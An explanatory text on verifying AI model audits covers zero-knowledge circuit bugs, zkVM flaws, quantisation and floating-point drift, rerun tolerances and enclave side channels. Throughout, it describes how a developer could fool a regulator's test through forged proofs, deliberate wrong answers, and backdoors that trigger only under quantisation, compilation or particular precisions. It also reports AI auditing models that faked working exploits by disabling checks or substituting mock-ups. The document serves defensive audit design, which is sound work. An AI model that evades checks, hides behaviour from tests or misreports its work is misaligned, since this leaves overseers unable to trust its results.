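### A missing check in integer division

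A circuit can add and multiply, but it has no operation for dividing whole numbers and rounding down. Instead, the prover supplies the quotient *q* and the remainder *r*, and the circuit checks that

*n* = *q* · *d* + *r*.

Dividing 17 by 5 gives a quotient *q* = 3 and a remainder *r* = 2. If a circuit's arithmetic wraps round to 0 at 101 and the circuit checks only that 5*q* + *r* = 17, the prover can choose any *q* and calculate the *r* that satisfies the equation. For *q* = 50, *r* has to be 17 − 250 = −233, which wraps round to 70. The circuit accepts these values because 50 × 5 + 70 = 320 = 3 × 101 + 17, which wraps round to 17.

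A remainder must be smaller than the divisor, so the circuit should also check that *r* is between 0 and 4. This rules out *q* = 50 but leaves five solutions, one for each remainder. For example, *q* = 64 and *r* = 0 pass, because 64 × 5 is also 320. So the circuit must also limit *q*. If *q* is at most 19, the right-hand side never reaches 101, and only the correct answer remains. Real systems use far larger primes, but they need both checks for the same reason.

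Circuits for neural networks use this kind of division constantly. A proof system works with whole numbers, so the software multiplies every weight and activation (a number that one layer passes to the next) by a fixed scale and rounds the result. Suppose the scale is 100, so that 1.5 becomes 150 and 0.4 becomes 40. Their product is 6,000, which represents 0.6 at a scale of 10,000. The circuit has to divide by 100 to get 60, which represents 0.6 at the original scale. Rounding loses some precision even when the prover is honest, but a missing range check allows much larger errors. The prover could claim a quotient of −5,000 and a remainder of 506,000, which would replace an activation of 0.6 with one of −50.

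A language model gives every possible next token a score, and in a test it usually picks the highest-scoring token. A developer that can choose the activations behind those scores can choose the answers, and it needs at least 951 of the 1,000 answers to be wrong to pass the regulator's test. The commitment would not expose the cheat, because the developer would be using its real weights and their hash would match.

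### How EZKL and zkml add the checks

In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the checks that two frameworks, EZKL and zkml, add when they turn a trained network into a circuit. Some of the researchers behind ZkAudit helped to build zkml.

EZKL sends every range check through a single shared component. To rescale a value, it splits the value into digits in base 16,384 and uses this component to check each digit. For functions that a circuit cannot compute directly, such as the sigmoid, EZKL uses a table of permitted input–output pairs and relies on the earlier digit checks to keep inputs within the table's range. In zkml, each operation has its own checks. Rescaling takes a single division step, with no splitting into digits, and every table has a separate range check before it. A mistake in EZKL's shared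 component could therefore affect a whole network, while zkml's programmers have more places where they could forget a check.

All this checking takes a lot of computation, and much of it is redundant, because each operation comes with every check it would need on its own. Developers therefore have a reason to remove checks, which is risky. Suppose a circuit requires *x* + *y* = 10 and checks that *x* and *y* are each between 0 and 10. Either check can be removed safely, because it follows from the other check and the equation. If both are removed, however, the circuit accepts *x* = −5 and *y* = 15.

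Xue and colleagues wrote a tool that removes a constraint only if it can still derive the same limits from the constraints that remain. On 13 circuits with 6,000 to 25 million constraints, it removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and cut proving time by 33.4%. A general-purpose solver that gives exact answers took 11.4 hours on a circuit with 116 constraints, while the tool found the same result in 0.06 seconds. The solver failed to finish any of four larger circuits within a day, the largest of which had about 7,200 constraints.

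The tool guarantees that the smaller circuit accepts exactly the same witnesses as the original, so if the original lacked a check, the smaller one lacks it too. Some public code is unsafe to begin with. Xue and colleagues describe circomlib-ml, a commonly cited library of machine-learning circuits, as "toy-level and under-constrained", and had to add checks before using it in their experiments.

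### What auditors have found

*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, a popular family of short, non-interactive proofs. It draws on 107 security audits, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of well-known projects, and sorts the vulnerabilities by where they occurred.

| Layer | What it contains | Vulnerabilities | Break soundness |
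|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | The equations for the computation | 99 | 94 |
| Backend | The setup, prover and verifier | 23 | 17 |
| Integration | The application around the proof | 13 | 11 |
| Frontend | The compiler and witness generator | 6 | 2 |
| Total | | 141 | 124 |

About 88% of the vulnerabilities could let the system accept a false statement. Another 14 made the system fail on true statements, and only three leaked secrets. Of the 99 circuit bugs, 34 came from incorrectly translating the program's logic into equations, and 25 came from failing to restrict a component's inputs, often because its author expected another part of the system to do it. In another 14, the code computed a value correctly but no equation checked it.

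These figures describe what auditors found and reported, mostly in blockchain projects. They do not show how often circuits for neural networks have such bugs. Auditors also spend much of their time on circuits, which may partly explain why circuits dominate the table. Many of the reports did not include a working attack, and Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no disclosed malicious attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because a forged proof may leave no trace.

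Soundness bugs in a circuit are harder to guard against in an AI audit than on a blockchain. Usually only the prover can exploit such a bug, so some blockchain projects allow only authorised companies to produce proofs. A regulator can't rely on this safeguard, because the prover is the developer under audit.

The usual automated way to look for bugs is fuzzing, or running software on many random inputs and watching for failures. It is fairly good at finding true statements that a system wrongly rejects. It often misses soundness bugs, because the honest code computes a correct witness for every input, so the missing equation has no effect. Chaliasos and colleagues suggest generating slightly wrong witnesses instead. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis did something similar in 2025 with Arguzz, a tool that alters values while a zkVM is running, as a dishonest prover might. They tested six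 zkVMs and found 11 bugs in three of them.

### Bugs in and around zkVMs

Since a zkVM's circuit describes a processor, many users can share one circuit, which experts can examine closely. But a single missing equation can affect every user. The verifier and the guest program, which is the ordinary program that the zkVM runs, can also have bugs.

RISC Zero disclosed a missing constraint in its processor circuit in 2025. A malicious prover could make the machine read an instruction's two inputs from the same register, a small slot where a processor holds a number. The prover could then prove that dividing 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, because the machine would divide 5 by 5 instead. A regulator could therefore have written a correct test program, compiled it itself and still accepted a false score.

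Verifiers have also had flaws. One affected releases 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 of SP1, a zkVM made by Succinct, and a regulator that used any of these versions would have to revisit the proofs it accepted. The security firm OtterSec (2026) described how it broke six zkVMs. It called the numbers that a prover supplies and the verifier then uses in its own equations "the usual suspects".

The bug that OpenVM, another zkVM, fixed in 2026 closely resembles the division example. Some guest programs need to verify other proofs. A developer might prove each of the regulator's 1,000 questions separately, then use a zkVM to combine the proofs into one. If the separate proofs use KZG on BN254, the guest program has to check pairings. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) explains that the first stage of a pairing check produces a number *f*. The second stage raises *f* to an enormous power and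 tests whether the result is 1.

The second stage is too expensive to run inside a proof, so OpenVM's library asked the prover for two extra numbers, *c* and *u*, and checked that

*f* · *u* = *c*^λ,

where λ is a fixed exponent. This shortcut is valid only if *u* belongs to a particular smaller set of numbers. The library checked that *c* was not zero but did not check *u*. A cheating prover could therefore set *c* = 1 and *u* = 1/*f*, which makes both sides equal 1 for any *f*, and so pass off any false pairing equation as true. A fuzzer that changed *c* or *u* at random would almost never come across such a pair.

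The fix tests whether three of the six coefficients that represent *u* are zero. OpenVM's maintainers rated the bug critical, and its entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, *CVE-2026-46669* (2026), gives it a score of 8.7 out of 10. The flaw was in a library that guest programs could use, and OpenVM's own proof system was sound throughout. Programs that never check pairings were unaffected.

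### Machine-checked proofs and their assumptions

The most thorough response to missing constraints is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the equations match a specification. The company Axiom divides this into three steps: extracting a formal model from the production code, writing down the intended behaviour, and proving that the two agree. If either of the first two steps contains an error, a correct proof may not show that the production code behaves as intended.

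In October 2025 Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified the core of SP1 Hypercube, a version of the SP1 zkVM, in the proof assistant Lean. The work covered 62 instructions of RISC-V, the open processor design that SP1 imitates. Gunton (2026) examined the theorems and their assumptions in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*. A typical theorem concerns one instruction. If the equations hold for one step of the computation, and SP1 and the official RISC-V model start that step in the same state, they also finish it in the same state.

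This would exclude a bug like RISC Zero's within a single instruction, but a test of a language model takes billions of steps. Any conclusion about a whole run also depends on two assumptions that the Lean proofs don't cover: that the circuit links the steps correctly, and that the program reads back from memory what it stored there. The proofs also assume that an optional memory-protection feature is off. When it is on, the equations Gunton examined no longer force every executed instruction to come from the loaded program, so a regulator relying on the proofs should check this setting.

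Gunton also describes a bug that the Lean proofs missed and a standard test suite found. The RISC-V instruction JALR adds two numbers, sets the last bit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 did not set the last bit to zero. The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was a multiple of four, in which case the last bit is already zero and the omission makes no difference. SP1 passed 62 of the suite's 64 tests, failing on JALR and on one instruction that it had never supported. The bug would not help a dishonest developer. It would stop an honest one from proving some programs, but compilers rarely produce code that triggers it.

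A system can also combine formally verified circuits with unverified code that has bugs. *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* (2026) describes three bugs in the Fiat–Shamir code of one such system. One bug let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input. In an audit, the public input includes the commitment to the model, so a similar bug could let a developer attach last year's passing proof to this year's model.

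AI has made formal proofs much easier to write. Claude wrote most of the Lean proofs for VEIL, a method from Succinct for adding the zero-knowledge property to hash-based proofs. But Dalal, Hemo and colleagues warn in *VEIL* that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match their paper or any implementation, and that people still have to check this.

### AI auditors

Chaliasos and Pham found the OpenVM bug with zkao, an AI auditing tool that their company sells. They had first tried two successive generations of general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both with simple prompts and with instructions from their own experts. The models made valid observations and confidently labelled several of them critical or high in severity, but none were exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham think the models struggled because two parts of a zkVM can be insecure together even when each is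 secure on its own. Zkao, which also compares the code with the research literature, took more than nine and a half hours to scan OpenVM and reported many findings. The team did not have time to examine them all in depth, so the one confirmed bug is little evidence of how many others were real.

They also tried to filter out false alarms by asking models to write a working attack for each bug they reported. The models often wrote attacks that appeared to succeed even when the bug did not exist, for instance by disabling a check or replacing part of the system with a mock-up. Reviewing these attacks took longer than reviewing the original reports. Newer models may do better, but a regulator should run any supposed attack against the unmodified verifier before believing it.

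Other reviews used AI with more preparation. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits, which disclosed Frozen Heart, spent six months building tools with AI agents before it reviewed the Miden zkVM. The tools helped find a value that the prover supplied and the code failed to check. A malicious prover could have used it to forge signatures and steal money. The signature scheme, Falcon, should withstand quantum computers, but its mathematical strength did not protect against the missing check. The project also produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library.

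Human reviewers can miss a flaw for years. Orchard, Zcash's system for private payments, had a bug that allowed forgery from Orchard's launch in 2022 until developers patched the bug in 2026. According to Axiom, the bug survived four years of testing and audits before a security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models. A developer of advanced AI could run the same kind of search on the software used to audit it and keep any flaws it found secret.

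### Google's proof about a secret quantum circuit

The closest real parallel to an audit of a secret model comes from quantum computing. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin with far fewer resources than previously estimated. Most of them worked at Google, which did not want to publish instructions for an attack. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that a zero-knowledge proof would let others verify the result "without providing a roadmap for bad actors".

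The secret was a pair of quantum circuits, which are unrelated to the circuits in a proof system. A quantum circuit is a list of operations on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Both circuits performed point addition, the main building block of the attack. Google wanted to prove that they gave correct results and stayed within limits on the number of qubits, total operations, and Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates are hard to build in quantum hardware, so researchers count them to measure how demanding a circuit is to run.

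Google wrote a guest program for SP1 that computed a hash of the secret quantum circuit, derived 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, simulated the circuit on each input, and checked the resource counts against the limits. A quantum circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass every test with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130. An AI audit on a zkVM would have the same structure, with a secret file, a public hash, a set of tests and a count that must stay below a limit.

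Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (17 April 2026) presented a proof of an impossible result, and Google's original verifier accepted the proof.

| | Qubits | Total operations | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 17 million | 2.1 million |
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 17 million | 2.7 million |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 8.3 million | 0 |

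The forgery relied on two bugs. The first was in how the guest program read the secret file. Each operation in the file has a type number from 0 to 17, but the program never checked that the number was in this range. For each operation, the program first chose which counter to increase and then which calculation to perform. The compiler had turned each choice into a list of addresses. A type number that was too large made the program read past the end of the first list and pick up an address from the second. The program then performed the Toffoli operation without counting it. The forged circuit actually contained almost 6 million Toffoli gates.

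The second bug was that the program did not require a Toffoli gate's three qubits to be different. If all three are the same qubit *q*, the gate always resets it to 0, which no real quantum gate can do because quantum gates must be reversible. This reset let Trail of Bits build its calculation from ordinary, irreversible logic and skip the resource-intensive work of cleaning up intermediate results. The first version still needed 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's best, and the team had to improve the underlying arithmetic to get down to 1,164.

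Trail of Bits describes these as bugs in Google's prover code. More precisely, they were in the guest program, the program whose execution is being proved. This distinction matters because a bug in software that only the prover runs can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement. SP1's circuit and proof system correctly proved that Google's compiled program had run to the end and reported zero Toffoli gates.

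Google corrected the program in mid-April, as Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, and published new proofs for the same two quantum circuits. The verification key depends on the compiled program, so the corrected version has a different key. A verifier that uses the new key will reject the forgery.

An outside researcher later confirmed Google's scientific claim. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports that André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria published similar circuits about two months after Google's announcement. One needs 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates. A regulator auditing an AI model could not expect this kind of confirmation, because an outsider who trained a similar model would learn little about the knowledge stored in the developer's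 own model.

In an AI audit, the file of weights would take the place of the secret quantum circuit. If the regulator's guest program read this file as carelessly as Google's read the circuit, a developer could prepare a file that makes the program skip the counter for right answers, and prove a score of zero. The commitment would not prevent this if the developer had committed to the doctored file. Google's proofs and the forgery each came with a valid hash, and a hash does not show whether the file behind it is malformed.

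The simplest defence is to have the guest program check everything it reads. Google's programmers had switched off some safety checks in the programming language Rust, presumably because each check adds to the computation needed for the proof. For a one-off audit, the extra computation is probably worthwhile. Reviewers should also examine the compiled program, not just its source code. Rust does not define what happens when a type number is out of range, so Trail of Bits had to disassemble Google's compiled file to find out.

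Publishing the program helps too. Trail of Bits says it found the bugs only because Google had released its simulator with thorough instructions. A regulator can publish its test program without revealing the questions, because the questions can be a separate input.

Google could replace its proofs within weeks because it still had the secret circuits. An AI regulator would similarly need the developer to keep the committed weights and the test questions for as long as anyone relies on the score. If someone found a bug in the guest program, the developer could repeat the proof for the same test with a corrected version. Without the weights, nobody could tell whether the original score was genuine.

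## Rounding, quantisation and tolerance

A circuit with no missing constraints can still describe a different program from the one that answers users. The circuit computes with whole numbers, while the chips that serve a language model use floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation and keep a limited number of digits. Both programs use the same weights and architecture, so either could be called "the model", but they sometimes give different answers to the same question.

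Two programs agree numerically on an input if their outputs differ by no more than a stated tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, the outputs must match bit for bit. Rounding causes drift that nobody controls, which might change a few of the regulator's 1,000 answers. If the developer can steer the drift, either by building a model that reacts to rounding or by hiding a deliberate change inside the tolerance, it could change exactly the answers it needs to.

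### Why proofs use a quantised copy

The whole numbers in a circuit form a finite field, which has no decimal fractions or rounding. A circuit could imitate floating-point arithmetic, but *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) reports that this could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Proof systems therefore work on a quantised copy of the model. In the frameworks that Xue and colleagues studied, a real number *x* becomes the integer part of *x* · 2^*s*, where *s* sets the precision.

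Suppose *s* = 7, so the scale is 128, and the two leading candidates for the next token have logits (scores) of 0.300 and 0.298. The model that serves users picks the first. In the circuit, 0.300 × 128 = 38.4 and 0.298 × 128 = 38.144 both round to 38, so the two candidates tie.

If two tokens tie for the highest score and the circuit checks only that no other token scores higher than the chosen one, it accepts either. A developer who wants to fail the test can then choose the wrong answer at every tie. A fixed rule, such as taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, removes this choice, but the proved answer can still differ from the one users would get.

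With *s* = 9, the two logits become 153 and 152, and the tie disappears. But each extra bit doubles the size of any table that covers the same range of inputs, and makes overflow more likely, where a result is too large for the field. If numbers wrap round at 101, a circuit can represent −50 to 50 by treating 51 to 100 as negative. Then 7 × 8 = 56 becomes −45, so a strongly positive activation turns negative. In a real model, the product of two signed 16-bit numbers can reach 2^30, and a sum of 4,096 such products can reach 2^42. That is far below a 254-bit prime, but exceeds the primes near 2^31 that some fast hash-based systems use. The range checks described in the previous section stop a cheat from exploiting the wrap, but an honest developer whose activations exceed the range cannot produce a proof without clipping them, which changes the computation.

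Other errors come from lookup tables. Softmax, which a language model uses to weight each earlier token, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. A circuit has no operation for *e*^*x*, so it uses a table, as it does for normalisation steps and activation functions such as the sigmoid. A 16-bit table has 65,536 entries, and each input is rounded to the nearest one. Designers must fix the tables and scales before the proof begins, usually based on sample texts, so an unusual question may produce values they did not plan for.

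Yoon and colleagues measured the loss of quality by simulating quantised copies of nine language models, including one with 30 billion parameters. Reducing the precision of activations did considerably more harm than reducing that of weights. In some cases the lookup tables did the most damage, even when the rest of the quantised model was accurate. In the larger models, the problem was often the table for 1/√*x*, used in a step that rescales all of a token's activations by their typical size. This function is steep near zero (it falls from 10 at *x* = 0.01 to about 7.1 at *x* = 0.02), which may explain why a coarse table does badly. Increasing the precision of that one table brought quality almost back to the original level.

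Using fewer bits also did not reduce proving time in proportion, so a regulator has little reason to accept a less precise copy for the sake of speed. The simulation left several operations in floating point, including calculating attention scores, so a complete circuit might lose more accuracy. Two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, had tested their quantisation only on the small models in their own papers.

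Yoon and colleagues define a copy's fidelity error as its average difference from the original over some set of inputs. A small average is weak evidence for the regulator, because a copy can match the original on everyday text and still lose rare facts about chemistry. A developer might even cause this deliberately. Researchers have already built models that behave well until somebody quantises them, and then show a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A developer under audit would want the opposite, a model whose dangerous knowledge disappears in the quantised copy. The most direct defence is to serve users the quantised copy, with the same integer arithmetic. If the developer refuses, the regulator can also test the original in an enclave and compare the two sets of answers.

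### Why floating-point results vary

Keeping the original floating-point model does not give the regulator a single program to audit either, because the order of additions can change the result. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so it cannot represent 2^24 + 1, and adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24. Computed from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is therefore 0, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 is 1.

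A neural network adds up thousands of products for each activation, and a GPU splits these sums into parts that it computes in parallel. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the split often depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size changes with traffic, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, the other requests can also affect which parts a token reaches.

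Numerical results also depend on the hardware. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), software libraries choose different routines for different chips, and the matrix-multiplication units in NVIDIA's GPUs round intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

These differences start out tiny, but one changed token can change everything the model writes after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different texts, even though the software always took the highest-scoring token.

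Compilers, which translate a model into faster code for a particular chip, also reorder the arithmetic. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), three unmodified compilers changed the outputs of image classifiers by between about 10^−6 and 10^−12. On random samples of 100 images, the compiled and original classifiers always chose the same label. But when Chen and colleagues searched for inputs on which a model's top two scores were almost equal, they found inputs for which compiling changed the predicted label in 31 of 100 popular models. Random tests can therefore miss disagreements that a targeted search would find.

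### Networks that detect where they are running

In June 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed how to build a network that exploits such differences to target formal verifiers, programs that try to prove a property of a neural network for a whole range of inputs. (They are unrelated to the verifier in a zero-knowledge proof.) Here the property was that small changes to an image of a handwritten digit would never change its label from the network.

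The attack adds a neuron whose inputs are always 1, so its output is the sum of its weights. With weights of 2^24, 1 and −2^24, the neuron outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Further connections use this output to switch on a backdoor that changes the network's predictions. With the same weights, one version recognised 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

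Three other versions detect the order of additions. The hardest to catch uses 512 weights of 1, followed by a huge number and its negative. Added from left to right, they give 512. If the huge number comes first, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the total is 0, which triggers the backdoor.

Szász and colleagues ran the order-detecting networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then used 100 test images to try all four kinds of network on eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran β-CROWN in three configurations, which made ten set-ups.

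| What triggers the backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order 1: repeated groups of large and small weights | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order 2: 512 tiny weights, then a huge pair | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3: 512 weights of 1, then a huge pair | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The verifiers failed because they bounded the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. They allow for rounding in their own calculations, but the deployed network adds in a different order or at a different precision, so its output can fall outside those bounds. Szász and colleagues proved that this can happen with the main methods these verifiers use. A verifier can give a valid guarantee if the deployment's order and precision never change and the verifier follows them exactly. Covering every possible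 order would be much harder, and Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method exists.

The experiment used a small network, and none of the eight environments triggered the version that is hardest to detect. But a developer under audit is well placed to use such an attack, because it knows its own servers and supplies the weights. A weight of 2^24 would look odd to anyone who inspected the file, but the regulator can't inspect it.

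The same idea could work against proof systems, although Szász and colleagues did not test them. Arithmetic in a finite field is exact as long as the numbers fit, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is always 1 in a circuit. A developer could use this to make a model behave harmlessly in the proof and differently when deployed in 32-bit arithmetic. Quantisation might clip the large weight and disable this detector, but a developer who knows the clipping rule could design another that survives it.

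Chen and colleagues built a subtler backdoor that compilation activates. They split a network in two and adjusted it to greatly magnify the compiler's tiny rounding differences before they reach the second half. They tested this on six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, and predictions on ordinary inputs did not change. A regulator that tested only the uncompiled model would miss this behaviour, so the commitment should cover the compiled code and its settings as well as the weights.

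### Checking by running the model again

A second party can also check a developer's computation by rerunning a sample of it and accepting small differences in the results. This takes far less computation than a proof, but the checker needs the model's weights. If the model is secret, the rerun has to be done by a trusted auditor or inside an enclave.

The auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept. Too small a tolerance causes false alarms when an honest developer's results drift, while too large a tolerance lets a dishonest developer hide deliberate changes. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) states that its own scheme treats any change within the calibrated error budget as floating-point noise, even a deliberate one.

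*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations from the model's last layer. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in 258 bytes, and the checker recomputes them. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The method rejects a result if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, and also limits the differences between mantissas. Across several GPUs and versions of the attention software, honest runs differed in at most 28 exponents. At least 67 exponents differed when the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when they substituted another model.

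TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after examining the errors, so new hardware could produce worse results. They also found only a small gap between the usual 16-bit format and an 8-bit one that is cheaper to run, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect. Undetected fine-tuning matters to the regulator because a little extra training might bring back dangerous knowledge that the developer had suppressed. TOPLOC is already in use, however, and *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run that relied on it to check work from untrusted computers.

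Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, needs only the text of the reply. Many systems choose the next token by adding random numbers to the logits and taking the largest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, only differences in the logits can make them choose different tokens. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched. When two tokens differ, the method measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for the checker's choice.

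At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method detected a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a milder change, storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method did worse when it had to accept several kinds of hardware that an honest provider might use. It could no longer reliably detect a small increase in sampling randomness in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, although it could when the provider and checker used the same set-up. One software package that an honest provider might use drifted about as much as the 8-bit change, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. Excluding a package from an audit in this way restricts which software providers may use.

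These figures concern specific changes, and a dishonest provider who knows the test can choose a different change. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured what such a provider could achieve. Its system sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network, such as one matrix multiplication. The researchers played the dishonest provider, nudging every intermediate result as far as the tolerance allowed to make the model choose another label or token. They compared three ways of setting the tolerance.

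| Tolerance | BERT-large (text) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed worst-case rounding error | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Statistical bound on rounding error | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Three times the largest drift measured across GPUs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are success rates, and the ranges cover targets that started closer to or further from the model's own choice. The guaranteed bound never causes a false alarm for an honest provider that follows the floating-point standard, but it is so loose that some attacks succeed. Measured drift in language models was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. Tolerances based on the measured drift stopped every attack and raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, or three false alarms in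 a test of 1,000 questions.

Yao and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, whereas most language models run in 16-bit formats. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both with AFTUNE, a system that records activations at a few points in the network and later recomputes sections of it in an enclave. In bfloat16, the common 16-bit format, errors from honest recomputation were often as large as the changes an attacker needed to alter the output, so no threshold could separate the two without many false alarms. In 32-bit arithmetic, these errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful attack was easy to distinguish from them. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32 bits as the minimum for checking inference.

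They add that an attack on a live service would be difficult even in bfloat16, because the provider has to work out the right changes before the user expects a reply. This offers little reassurance to a regulator running a one-off test, where the developer may have hours to work on each question unless the regulator sets a strict time limit.

### Removing the tolerance

If the software always adds numbers in the same order, a rerun on the same type of chip should match exactly, and the auditor can set the tolerance to zero. Keeping the same order for every batch size makes the routines slower. *CoRun* (2026) measured the extra time over all the layers of a model as 9 to 19 milliseconds for each of four groups of matrix multiplications, and 14 milliseconds for attention. It proposes padding batches to a fixed size instead, so that most of the work can use the faster standard routines. *Vosti*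 (2026) warns that making the routines consistent is not enough, because the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results can also feed them different inputs.

For a test of 1,000 questions, these delays hardly matter, so the regulator could require one type of GPU and one version of the software, run each question by itself and insist on identical results. But a model can also detect such a set-up. On a GPU running the PyTorch library, the first order-detecting network of Szász and colleagues scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% with batches of ten. A developer could reverse the trigger so that its model behaves well on single questions and badly on batches. The regulator should therefore use the batch sizes and settings of the live service, and have the developer record them so that the auditor can repeat each run exactly.

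## What leaks from a secure enclave

Testing the original model in an enclave avoids the errors from quantising it for a proof, but the regulator then relies on the chip to isolate the test. Isolation means that outsiders can neither read what is inside the enclave (confidentiality) nor alter it (integrity). Attestation is a separate check that lets the regulator verify which program the enclave loaded, but not whether anyone is watching or interfering with that program while it runs.

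An attack can break confidentiality without breaking integrity, or the reverse. A developer that can only read the regulator's questions will get an accurate score, but the test is no longer secret. If the developer can only change the count of right answers, the questions stay secret but the score is false. The attestation report can be genuine in both cases.

Most enclaves large enough for a language model are confidential virtual machines, whose memory the chip encrypts. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The host, the software that manages the physical machine, still decides when each virtual machine runs and which memory it gets. According to *SNPeek* (2025), Intel, AMD and Arm explicitly exclude leaks through page tables and processor caches from the threats they protect against. Some attacks therefore work even when the chip performs as its manufacturer promised.

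Whoever controls the host can try to steal the other party's secrets. A developer that hosts the test already has the model's weights and would want the questions. If a regulator or a cloud company hosts it, the weights are at risk.

### What the host can observe

| Channel | What the host sees | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | The order in which the enclave uses pages of memory, usually 4 kilobytes each | Control of memory management |
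| Single-stepping | The effects of individual instructions | Control of interrupts and, in the latest attack on TDX, a second virtual machine on the same processor core |
| Caches | Which 64-byte lines of memory the enclave used | Code on the same processor, usually with the host's privileges |
| Ciphertext | Whether a 16-byte block of encrypted memory has changed | Permission to read the encrypted memory |

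The host has to infer text or weights from patterns in these channels because it can't read them directly. Suppose a program looks up words in a table, and the entries for "toxin" and "tomato" are on different pages. A host that knows the layout can tell which of the two words the program looked up from the page it accesses.

The host can find out which pages an enclave uses by blocking access to them. When the enclave next tries to use a blocked page, it stops, and the chip reports to the host which page it was. The host unblocks that page, lets the enclave continue, and repeats the process. TDX keeps its page tables out of the host's reach, but Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *TDXRay* that the host can get the same information through functions Intel provides for routine tasks, such as moving a virtual machine to another computer.

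Single-stepping means interrupting the enclave after every instruction. Intel tried to prevent this by letting a random number of instructions run whenever the chip suspects an attack. Researchers first avoided detection by slowing the processor down. Intel improved the detection, but *TDXploit* (2025) then showed how to predict the random numbers, which made single-stepping more than 99.99% accurate. Hornetz and colleagues report that each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour. This is fast enough to attack a short calculation with a secret key, but far too slow to step through a whole test of a language model. Intel says it plans to fix the flaw.

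A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The host cannot read the enclave's data there, but it can tell whether the enclave has recently used an address by timing its own attempts to access that address. Giner, Neela and Gruss found a similar leak on AMD's chips, which remove the decrypted copy of a cache line when the host accesses the encrypted copy.

The ciphertext channel exists because the encryption depends only on a value and its address. For a value *v* at address *a*, the chip computes a mask *m* from *a* and stores

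*c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*,

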